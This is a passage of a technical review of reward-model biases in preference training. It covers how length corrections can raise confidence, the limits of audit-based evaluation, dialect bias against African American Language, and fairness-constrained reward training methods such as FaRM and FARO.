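A simple model shows how a penalty on length can raise confidence. Suppose that each response has a few measurable features, and that under the reference model these follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum of the features φ, with weights g. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the reference distribution by the exponential of the reward divided by β, which gives a density proportional to

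exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + gᵀφ/β).

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved from zero to

shift = Σg/β.

With two features of unit variance and a correlation of ρ between them, the shifts are

length: (length weight + ρ · confidence weight) / β

confidence: (confidence weight + ρ · length weight) / β.

Suppose ρ = −0.5, so longer responses tend to be less confident, and β = 1. The reward has a weight of 1 on length and 0.4 on confidence.

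| Length weight | Confidence weight | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncorrected) | 0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0 (bias removed) | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| −1 (bias reversed) | 0.4 | −1.2 | +0.9 |

The reward favours confidence equally in all three rows. In the first row, its preference for length hides this, because longer responses contain more hedging. Removing the length bias exposes the preference for confidence, and reversing the length bias adds to its effect. The penalty of λ = 8 probably resembles the last row, since it pushed length below its starting point.

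Whether the correction raises or lowers the shift in confidence depends on how length and confidence are correlated. If longer responses were more confident (ρ = 0.5), removing the length weight would reduce both biases, and the shift in confidence would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. A negative correlation is plausible for language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that models can write more when they are uncertain, by qualifying and elaborating their answers.

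A test of the reward model alone would miss the shift in confidence. The reward model's weight on length goes from 1 to 0 and its weight on confidence stays at 0.4, so the correction appears to have done what the developer wanted. But the shift depends on Σ, which describes the reference model's responses. This is the gap between the audit distribution and the policy-induced distribution.

### What can happen after a correction

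Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing two policies that start from the same reference model, one optimised against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward. They record how the two policies differ in average true reward, and whether they differ in the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature shifts |
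|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a real experiment, no average stays exactly the same, so they ignore differences within the margin of error. They class the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the other spurious feature. With MMLU accuracy as the true reward, the same run would count as neutral substitution.

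A correction can also be sensitive to the audit, meaning that its outcome changes with the data used to build it. In an example from Lamparth and colleagues, the reward includes the square of length, so extra length lowers the reward for very short responses but raises it for longer ones. An audit of average-length responses estimates the weight on length at 1. An audit of responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter than average estimates it at −1.4, so the resulting correction adds a bonus for length. With the same reference model, the first correction leads to harmful substitution and the second to contaminated success.

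The definition of substitution counts a shift in either direction, which is a weakness. If a length correction also made an overconfident policy less confident without changing the true reward, this would count as neutral substitution in the table, even though most developers would welcome it.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on an audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the audit.

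The proof uses four situations that differ only in the reference model. All four have the same audit data, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. By the Gaussian formula with β = 1, removing a length weight of 1 lowers confidence by the length–confidence correlation and quality by the length–quality correlation, so either one rises if its correlation with length is negative.

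| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5 in the middle two rows. The negative sign used here matches the earlier example, and the argument works equally well with either.)

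Any accuracy, win rate or correlation computed from the audit is the same in all four rows, because its inputs are the same. Adding test questions or measuring more features on the audit doesn't help, because the missing information is about the reference model.

Ranking tests also don't detect changes in scale. Doubling every score doesn't change their ranking, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.4, the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model is 0.87 before the correction and 0.4 after. If the developer then scaled the scores back to their original spread, the shift in confidence would be 0.87 instead of 0.4.

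Audits can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that identical audit results can precede different outcomes, not how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the quality of the resulting policies of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The proof also requires the audit responses to be distributed differently from the reference model's own. If the audit uses the reference model's responses, a developer who knows β can reweight them by the exponential of the reward to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

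A second theorem shows that three things are sufficient for an evaluator to identify the outcome correctly: responses from the policies optimised before and after the correction, the true reward of those responses, and a list of the spurious features to measure on them. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the evaluator then has every quantity in the table of outcomes. The theorem also applies to DPO, since the evaluator only needs the two policies.

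### Retesting two length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Fein and colleagues' null-space projection and the rival correction, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), on the five reward models from the previous section. The rival correction uses a locally weighted regression to estimate the overall relation between length and reward. It had improved results on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

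Among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the calibration often replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones. The table's win rate is how often a judge preferred the response a reward model chose with the calibration to the one it chose without, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | Correlation within prompts, after | Win rate |
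|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

On arithmetic problems, the calibration instead left all five reward models favouring longer solutions to the same problem. The share of correct choices fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for AllenAI Llama.

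Differences between prompts probably explain the reversal. Some AlpacaEval prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, which makes the relation between length and reward steeper overall than within a single prompt. Subtracting this steeper relation penalizes length too much. In arithmetic, harder problems may lead to longer solutions with lower scores, so the calibration subtracts a negative relation, which adds a bonus for length.

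The effects on the chosen AlpacaEval responses were small, and the within-prompt correlation predicted them poorly. Skywork Qwen 0.6B had both the largest reversal and the best win rate. The null-space projection had a higher win rate than the calibration for every reward model except AllenAI Llama. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in this test, so they can't tell whether the losses came from overcorrection or harmful substitution.

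### Shorter responses and sycophancy

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues reanalysed data from Cheng and colleagues' Stanford study of personal advice, using posts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. They had 14,375 responses from eight language models, and an AI judge had labelled whether each response endorsed what the person did.

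Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), perhaps because disagreeing tactfully takes more words. At roughly four characters per token, a length penalty of λ = 8 would give endorsing responses an advantage of about 2.5 points. A penalty could therefore favour responses that take the user's side.

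The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, which had no reliable association with the length of the longer response. The verdict and the AI judge's label agreed in only 72% of cases. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate was 58% without a penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. The original model's rate was already 65%, which may have left little room for an increase.

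### A review of 30 published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show success as the reviewers define it.

In five of the 30, a measure of true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the calibration and the null-space projection, the evidence comes from the retest. A third method, by Singhal and colleagues, balances the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data. On one dataset it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another, a simulated judge preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one only 44% of the time. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, and in one setting the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. They said the drop was not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues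 estimate that it was.

Twelve others improved some measure of quality in the trained policy or its chosen responses but didn't adequately track what else changed. They include Eisenstein and colleagues' reward model ensembles and the two-headed ODIN reward model. None of the 30 works measured the optimised policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.

The review also casts some doubt on ODIN's results. When Bu and colleagues reimplemented it on another dataset, its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues found a length-adjusted win rate of 12% for ODIN and 19% for the ordinary policy. But the model their ODIN policy started from had a higher rate than ODIN, 17%, so their implementation may have been faulty.

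The remaining thirteen works either trained no policy or didn't isolate how the correction affected the policy's quality. One of them, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026), criticises earlier methods for targeting a single bias or assuming simple linear correlations, and proposes a method that corrects several complex biases together. Correcting more biases leaves fewer for the policy to exploit, but the developer still has to test the optimised policy, because a joint correction built on audit data can also miss biases that the data doesn't reveal.

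Many of these methods may work well despite the lack of evidence. Few researchers would have thought to measure confidence when correcting for length.

### Checking the optimised policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a check with the following steps:

1. Optimise against both the original and the corrected reward, with best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run. Do this from at least two reference policies that come from different model families.
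2. Measure the quality of the resulting responses with a judge that is independent of the reward model.
3. Compare at least length, confidence and sycophancy between the policies trained with and without the correction.
4. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
5. If quality doesn't improve, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version helps, the full one overshot. If none does, the correction probably removed something that the reward model needed.

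They also advise building the correction from at least two audits with different sources of labels, such as people and an AI judge, to see whether the outcome changes. With best-of-n, the basic check takes fairly little compute, but best-of-n applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning and may miss problems that appear later in training. Their GRPO experiment tracked several features but used only one reference policy, so it doesn't meet the full standard.

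The check depends on someone having listed the right features. If a policy starts inventing quotations and nobody measures them, a harmful substitution can look like overcorrection, or like success if the quality judge also misses them. This risk is realistic for Skywork Llama. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who found that this reward model favoured several traits that an AI judge rated unfavourably, including fabricated quotations and triple spaces between words. Passing the check therefore shows only that no substitution occurred among the measured features.

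Someone must also decide which features on the list are spurious. A longer answer may be more informative as well as more padded. The definitions treat a feature as relevant if it still helps to predict the true reward once the other features are known, and a shift towards a relevant feature doesn't count as substitution. This cautious classification can miss a policy that keeps padding its answers long after more detail stops being useful.

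Averages can also hide changes. If confidence rises by 10 points on half of the prompts and falls by 10 on the other half, the average stays the same and the check shows no shift. A correction that affected groups of users in opposite ways could therefore go unnoticed.

Lamparth and colleagues didn't test any demographic features. One of the 30 works they reviewed, by Feng and colleagues, targets stereotypes. It reports accuracy on bias and general benchmarks but doesn't measure how other features of the model's responses changed. The framework could include a demographic trait of the response, such as the gender of the characters in a story. But a user's race or age belongs to the prompt, so training the policy can't change its average, and adding it to the list of features would reveal nothing. To find out whether a correction harms one group of users, a developer would have to compare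 the quality, length and confidence of responses before and after the correction, separately for each group.

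## Lower scores for African American Language, and training under fairness constraints

Few users state their race in a prompt, but many write in a dialect. Researchers can therefore test a reward model for group bias by putting the same text into two dialects and comparing the scores. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*.

Mire and colleagues compared African American Language with White Mainstream English, which others call Standard American English. African American Language is a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. Other researchers call it African American English or African American Vernacular English. It has its own consistent grammar. Speakers may leave out "is" ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), use "be" for habitual actions ("he be working") or combine negatives ("ain't nobody").

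### Making the matched texts

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench and removed examples with computer code, which a dialect translator would break, leaving 1,843. They then translated the prompts and responses with two sets of rules. VALUE changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and PhonATe respells words to reflect pronunciation, so that "with" becomes "wiff".

Speakers of the dialect had checked both sets of rules on other texts. For VALUE, a majority of three speakers accepted each rule's changes at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak the dialect gave PhonATe 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but 3.01 for sounding natural. Some translations are garbled, with "make" becoming "mac", "manage" becoming "manned" and "upload" becoming "uploat". A lower score for such text could be due to the errors rather than the dialect.

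The translations also contain relatively little of the dialect. A classifier that other researchers had built from tweets and census data gave an average probability of being African American Language of 0.06 to the original chosen responses, 0.10 to their translations, and 0.39 to texts that people had written in the dialect.

Those texts come from a second, human-written set of 2,365 pairs. Most pairs consist of a tweet in the dialect and a human rewrite in mainstream English, and the rest come from other online sources and transcribed speech. The set has no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. They used the set only to compare scores between dialects, because it has no chosen and rejected responses.

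### Accuracy on dialect text

All 17 reward models picked the chosen response less often after translation. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, or about 74 extra errors in 1,843 examples. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant.

Some of the errors matter for safety. Given a request in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but it scored "1234" higher when the request was translated into African American Language.

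The reward model may have understood the request but penalized the refusal for nonstandard spelling. The translation rules change many words in a long refusal but leave "1234" unchanged. Suppose the refusal leads by 1 point in mainstream English and each altered word lowers its score by 0.1 points. With 15 altered words, it would lose 1.5 points and fall behind. Such a penalty could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues print, four have a rejected response that the translation barely changed or didn't change at all, though they picked these examples as illustrations, so the proportion may not be typical.

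Another possible cause is that the reward models were trained on little text in the dialect. Mire and colleagues found public preference data for 13 of the models, and the classifier's average score for African American Language in these data was between 0.05 and 0.08.

The accuracy test also assumes that translation doesn't change which response is better. Mire and colleagues kept the original labels and did not ask speakers of the dialect to compare the translated responses.

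### Scores for matched texts

Mire and colleagues then compared the scores of the two versions of each text. They report Cohen's d, the average difference in standard deviations, which is positive when the mainstream version scores higher. The table shows results for seven of the 17 reward models.

| Reward model | Machine-translated texts | Human-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
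| Eurus-RM 7B | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

On machine-translated texts, every reward model scored mainstream English higher than African American Language, with effect sizes (d) between 0.44 and 1.03. On human-written texts, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The three strongest preferences for African American Language came from DPO-trained models, whose implicit rewards Mire and colleagues used as scores.

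In a second analysis of the human-written texts, nine of the 17 reward models gave lower scores to texts that the classifier rated as more dialectal. Two of those nine favoured the dialect when the content matched. The matched pairs are better evidence because the second analysis compares texts with different content.

In the last test, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared a reply in African American Language with the same reply in mainstream English. All 17 reward models favoured the mainstream reply whether the prompt was in mainstream English (average d of 0.62) or African American Language (0.57), so the user's own dialect made almost no difference.

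This result has the most direct consequences for training. Both replies answer the same prompt, so any per-prompt constant in the reward cancels, and best-of-n or GRPO would favor the mainstream reply. But Mire and colleagues used only machine-translated replies for this test, so garbled words in the translations may explain some of the preference.

### How far to trust machine-translated tests

The direction of translation may help explain why the two sets disagree. In the RewardBench examples, the dialect text is translated from the mainstream text. In the human-written set, the dialect text is usually the original and the mainstream text is the rewrite. A reward model that scored original texts higher than rewritten ones would favour mainstream English in the first set and the dialect in the second. This can't be the whole explanation, since six reward models favoured mainstream English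 in both. The human-written set also differs in other ways, such as its empty prompts and social-media content.

Translating a text into the other dialect and back would help to separate these effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) has 17,479 tweets in the dialect that could be used for this, each with a machine translation into mainstream English and a translation back. If a reward model scored the original tweet well and the back-translation badly, the translation would be the cause of the low score. The study used the tweets to test language models, not reward models.

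Its results make it harder to attribute the bias to translation. Given the beginning of a tweet in the dialect, all six language models preferred a mainstream continuation to the one in the dialect. Only the mainstream text was translated, so garbled dialect can't be the cause. The models might still have favoured the mainstream text because another language model wrote it, which may have made it more predictable to them.

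The same study cites evidence that synthetic dialect understates the effects of real dialect, the opposite of what Mire and colleagues found for scores. Both can be true because a machine-translated test may understate the effects if its rules change only a few points of grammar and leave the text too close to mainstream English, or overstate them if its respelling rules produce words that no speaker would write.

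Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Speakers of the dialect, rather than machine translation, rewrote the prompts, which were reasoning problems. Each model scored the same correct answer after the mainstream and dialect versions of a problem. Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference, but the effects were small (d of at most 0.25) and changed direction between tasks. On average, answers scored 0.43 points higher after the mainstream version on algorithm problems, but 0.08 points higher after the dialect version on logic and 0.14 points higher on planning. There was no significant difference on mathematics.

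These differences may not affect a policy, because Elle's test varies only the prompt, and adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Detecting a harmful bias requires comparing at least two responses to each prompt.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to one prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Words and fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". The two groups also differ in meaning, but the result is still evidence against the idea that reward models penalise every dialect word.

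The evidence that reward models score human-written dialect lower is weak. The drop in accuracy and the preference for mainstream replies were consistent across models, but nobody has repeated either test with human-written responses in the usual format. Mire and colleagues call for a dataset of such responses.

### Which dialect a model should use

Lower accuracy on dialect text is a fault under almost any view, because it makes the reward signal less reliable for some users. Lower scores for replies in the dialect are harder to judge, because users may not want a model to imitate them. Mire and colleagues leave this question open and argue that speakers of the dialect should have a say in it.

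Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 judge text that language models had written in African American Language. Participants wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in the dialect in informal ones. Mire and colleagues also cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used the dialect than when it used mainstream English.

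Part of the problem is how well models write the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that their attempts often contain grammatical errors and reinforce stereotypes. But when Sandoval and colleagues gave models suitable prompts and examples, participants rated the output about as authentic as transcripts of real speech.

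Ideally, a reward model would favour mainstream English or the user's dialect depending on what the user asked for. Someone who asks in the dialect for help with a job application may want mainstream English. If they ask a model to continue a story in their own voice, changing the dialect spoils the result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A test of average scores can't measure whether the reward adapts to the request in this way.

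### Two audits of other groups

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* compared average rewards between eight academic fields, such as physics and economics. For each field, the researchers took 2,000 papers from a preprint server. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and they scored the real abstract as the response. They assumed that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average.

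None of the eight reward models did this, but the prompts differ between fields, so per-prompt constants could explain the differences in scores. The differences are statistically significant, but they don't show that economists would get worse answers. The published F statistics imply that the field accounts for 3% to 18% of the variation in scores.

The audit's evidence that better reward models are fairer is also weak. It divides the largest difference between groups by the average reward, which depends on an arbitrary constant. For example, group averages of 1 and 2 differ by 67% of their mean, but adding 10 to every score reduces this to 9% without changing the difference between the groups. Nemotron, the top model on RewardBench, had the second-smallest difference by this measure but the second-largest F statistic.

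Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how well nine reward models predict people's choices. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from many countries rated responses and gave details about themselves. For each group, Li and colleagues calculated how often each reward model ranked two responses in the same order as the group's members did. Depending on the model, the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 3 to 8 for ethnicity and 1 to 6 for gender.

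This measure depends only on how responses to the same prompt are ranked, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. But the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be larger when there are many small groups. Suppose a reward model agrees equally well with ten groups, 65% of the time, and each group supplies 100 comparisons. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points. One of the nine reward models had a 10-point gap for religion that was not statistically significant. Most of the gaps for ethnicity and location were significant, so chance can't explain the whole pattern.

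In a second test, Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions as a member of each group. Answers written from a non-binary perspective received lower reward scores (−6.02) than those from male (−5.57) and female (−5.47) perspectives, and non-religious perspectives scored higher than those of every religion. Because a language model wrote the answers, a low score could be a penalty for the group's views or for a poor imitation of them.

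### Repairing a reward model after training

*Reward Model Perspectives* tried prompts that steer a reward model towards a target group's preferences, and found that this was not enough. Li and colleagues instead retrain the reward model. Their method, FaRM, takes pairs of answers from different groups' perspectives that received very different scores, and minimises

(1 − λ) · average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖².

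Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters and θ₀ for their original values. The developer has to find a value of λ between 0 and 1, because at λ = 1 the model doesn't change, and at λ = 0 the easiest solution is to give every answer the same score, which makes the model useless.

For a Llama-based reward model with 3 billion parameters, FaRM reduced the gap in agreement, averaged over nine attributes, from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. The mean squared difference between paired scores fell from 2.67 to 0.45. But the model's average over the four categories of RewardBench also fell, from about 91 to 82. A smaller Gemma-based model lost about 5 points.

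The fall in squared differences is not convincing evidence of fairness, because multiplying every score by 0.41 would produce the same fall without changing any rankings. The gap in agreement also shrank, which rescaling can't cause, so FaRM must have changed some rankings. According to Li and colleagues, agreement improved for groups that the original had predicted poorly and may have declined slightly for some that it had predicted well.

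### Fairness constraints during training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build fairness into the original training of the reward model. Their method, FARO, uses p, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the response a person actually chose. A high average p for a group means that the reward model predicts its choices well. Choi and colleagues adapt three definitions from research on fair classifiers, each of which limits the difference in average p between groups:

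- **Demographic parity** compares the average over all of each group's comparisons.
- **Equalised odds** makes the comparison twice, once for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and once for pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- **Counterfactual fairness** compares groups separately at each level of another attribute that may legitimately affect the reward, such as age.

The constraints' names can mislead. Demographic parity usually means that a classifier gives favourable decisions to every group at the same rate, whether or not the decisions are correct. Here p refers to the response that the person chose, so the constraint equalises how well the reward model predicts each group's choices. Counterfactual fairness usually means that a decision about someone would stay the same if their race or gender had been different. Choi and colleagues' version is demographic parity within subgroups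 and doesn't change anyone's attributes.

Equalised odds also differs from the usual definition, because it sorts the pairs by whether the reward model ranked them correctly. Suppose that in both groups the average p is 0.8 for correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 for wrongly ranked ones, but the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly for one group and 60% for the other. Equalised odds then holds exactly, despite the 30-point gap in accuracy. The overall averages are 0.75 and 0.60, so the demographic parity gap is 0.15.

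FARO adds the chosen constraint to the Bradley–Terry loss:

minimise over reward models, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: Bradley–Terry loss + λ · constraint violations.

Each constraint has its own weight in λ. Training alternates between fitting the reward model and adjusting these weights. A weight rises when the model violates its constraint and falls when the model satisfies it with room to spare. Once a developer sets how large a gap to tolerate, the algorithm finds how strongly to penalise it.

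FARO limits the number of constraints by comparing every group with one reference group. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, so demographic parity requires 16 constraints instead of the 72 needed to compare every pair. The drawback is a looser limit between the other groups. If two groups may each differ from the reference by up to 0.05, they may differ from each other by up to 0.10.

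Equal prediction is not always a reasonable target. Suppose that 90% of one group prefers the first of two responses, and 70% of another group does. A reward model that predicted these rates exactly would have an average p of 0.82 for the first group and 0.58 for the second. Closing this gap would require making the model less certain about the first group or overconfident about the second. A group whose members often disagree will look badly served under demographic parity, even if the reward model predicts their preferences as well as possible.

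### What the guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining violation beyond the permitted gap is at most of the order of

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ) / n_min).

The first term, ρ, is the error from fitting the reward model imperfectly in each round. The second depends on R, the largest weight that a constraint may receive, and shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. More computation reduces both. The third depends on n_min, the number of comparisons from the smallest group, and only more data from that group reduces it.

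The third term shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons from the smallest group grows. If the constant that the formula leaves out is 1 and δ is 0.05, the term is 0.17 for 100 comparisons and 0.017 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.04, the size of the average accuracy drop for African American Language, would take about 1,900 comparisons. Defining groups by combinations of attributes such as race, gender and age makes the smallest group even smaller, so the guarantee is weakest for the people least represented in preference data.

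The proof also assumes that the problem is convex, meaning roughly that averaging good solutions gives another good one. FARO averages the parameters of the reward models from all the rounds. The reward models that developers use are neural networks, which are not convex in their parameters, so the proof doesn't establish the guarantee for them.

### From a fair reward to a fair policy

A further theorem states that fairness carries over from the reward to the policy. With the same reference model and KL penalty β, a policy trained on the FARO reward should be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from the small error above. Choi and colleagues argue that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities, so a reward with a smaller gap between groups must produce a policy with a smaller gap.

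Whether a reward model's fairness carries over to the policy depends on how one measures the policy's fairness. One option is DPO's implicit reward, which Choi and colleagues use when they extend their method to DPO. By this measure, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is as fair as the reward model it came from, because its differences in implicit reward match the reward model's differences in reward, which makes the gap between groups the same.

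Users are more likely to care how often they get the answer they prefer, which also depends on the reference model. Suppose everyone in groups A and B prefers the first of two responses. The reference model gives this response to A 50% of the time and to B 27% of the time. The ordinary reward model scores it 1 point higher than the alternative for A and 2 points higher for B, while the fair reward model scores it 1 point higher for both. With β = 1, the exact solution gives the following results.

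| | Average p, A | Average p, B | Preferred answer, A | Preferred answer, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Fair reward | 73% | 73% | 73% | 50% |

The reference model serves B poorly, and the ordinary reward happens to compensate for this. The fair reward removes this compensation, so the policy becomes less fair. A fair reward will help in other cases, but the theorem can't hold for every reasonable measure of fairness.

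A separate result limits how much fairness can deteriorate during training. The policy's fairness violation is at most that of the reference model plus √(2 · KL), where KL is the policy's distance from the reference model. The extra term is 0.2 at a KL of 0.02 and reaches 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities, at a KL of 0.5. Best-of-n with a thousand samples has a KL far above 0.5, so the limit gives no guarantee for optimisation of that strength.

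### Results with FARO

Choi and colleagues first tested FARO on US census data, comparing it with an ordinary classifier at predicting whether someone is employed. With the demographic parity constraint, the gap between groups fell from 0.037 to 0.007, while accuracy rose slightly from 87.7% to 88.9%. Because both models did the same task, the constraint probably caused the smaller gap.

For language, they trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small instruction-tuned models. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't give enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. The table shows the bias score for these questions, a measure of reliance on stereotypes.

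| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in all nine cases. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose for Phi-3 and changed by less than 1.5 points for Gemma and Qwen. Equalised odds helped least. But the table compares the FARO reward models with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the PRISM data or from the switch to reward scores.

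Choi and colleagues also sampled ten responses to each of a set of prompts that mention different identities, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With Gemma, these responses were 54% to 81% less toxic than those sampled directly, depending on the fairness constraint, but with Phi-3 and Qwen the reduction was under 10%. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the reward model treats groups more equally.

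In both tests, the reward model chose among fixed answers or samples. Choi and colleagues also varied β for Gemma and found settings that reduced the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy on BBQ. A direct test of their theorem would be to train two policies with the same β, one on a FARO reward and the other on an ordinary reward from the same data, and compare how well each policy serves every group.

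### What the constraints could do for dialect speakers

The constraints are better suited to the drop in accuracy than to Mire and colleagues' other two findings. A developer could treat comparisons in African American Language and in mainstream English as two groups and apply demographic parity. This requires enough comparisons in the dialect, preferably made by people who speak it, and existing preference data contain very few. The developer would also have to check the accuracy for each group, because a model can satisfy the constraint by predicting mainstream comparisons less well. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

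A reward model can satisfy the constraints and still give lower scores to text in African American Language. Suppose a good and a bad response score 3 and 1 in mainstream English, and their translations into African American Language score 1 and −1. The difference is 2 in both dialects, so p is 88% for both, and the reward model satisfies all three definitions. Yet each response scores 2 points lower in African American Language. If a policy samples both versions of the good response to one prompt, training will favour the mainstream one.

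If the penalty on dialect also causes the accuracy drop, as in the example of the refusal and "1234", a constraint on accuracy might reduce the penalty indirectly. But the reward model could also meet the constraint in other ways, such as learning to score very short answers lower after dialect prompts.

A preference for mainstream replies may also come from the labels. Suppose labellers choose the mainstream version of a reply 80% of the time, whichever dialect the prompt is in. A reward model that learns this preference predicts the labels equally well for prompts in either dialect, so FARO does not correct it. Recruiting more labellers who speak African American Language would help only if they choose differently, and even then the model may have to give a single score to a reply on which the groups disagree.

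FaRM's loss targets this kind of bias more directly. It would push the scores of the two dialect versions together if applied to matched replies under the same prompt. Wang and colleagues' penalty, which equalises rewards between bins, would do the same if dialect defined the bins. Reinforcement learning on counterfactual pairs could act on the policy instead. These methods all treat dialect as irrelevant to quality, which conflicts with what Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted. A better training set would include requests where the user's wishes are clear, such as a formal letter or a story in the user's own voice, with speakers of the dialect choosing between replies that differ only in dialect.

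## Values that reward models inherit from their base models

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on text, called the base model. The remedies for dialect bias change the comparisons or the training loss, but not the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much the base model affects the reward model's scores. They found that reward models built on Meta's Llama models favour words such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma models favour words such as "love".

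Developers want a reward model to represent the people who made the comparisons it learns from. If two reward models learn from the same comparisons and still score "freedom" and "love" differently, those people can't be the source of the difference. This is a problem even though neither model's preference is an error in the way that scoring a wrong sum above a right one is.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

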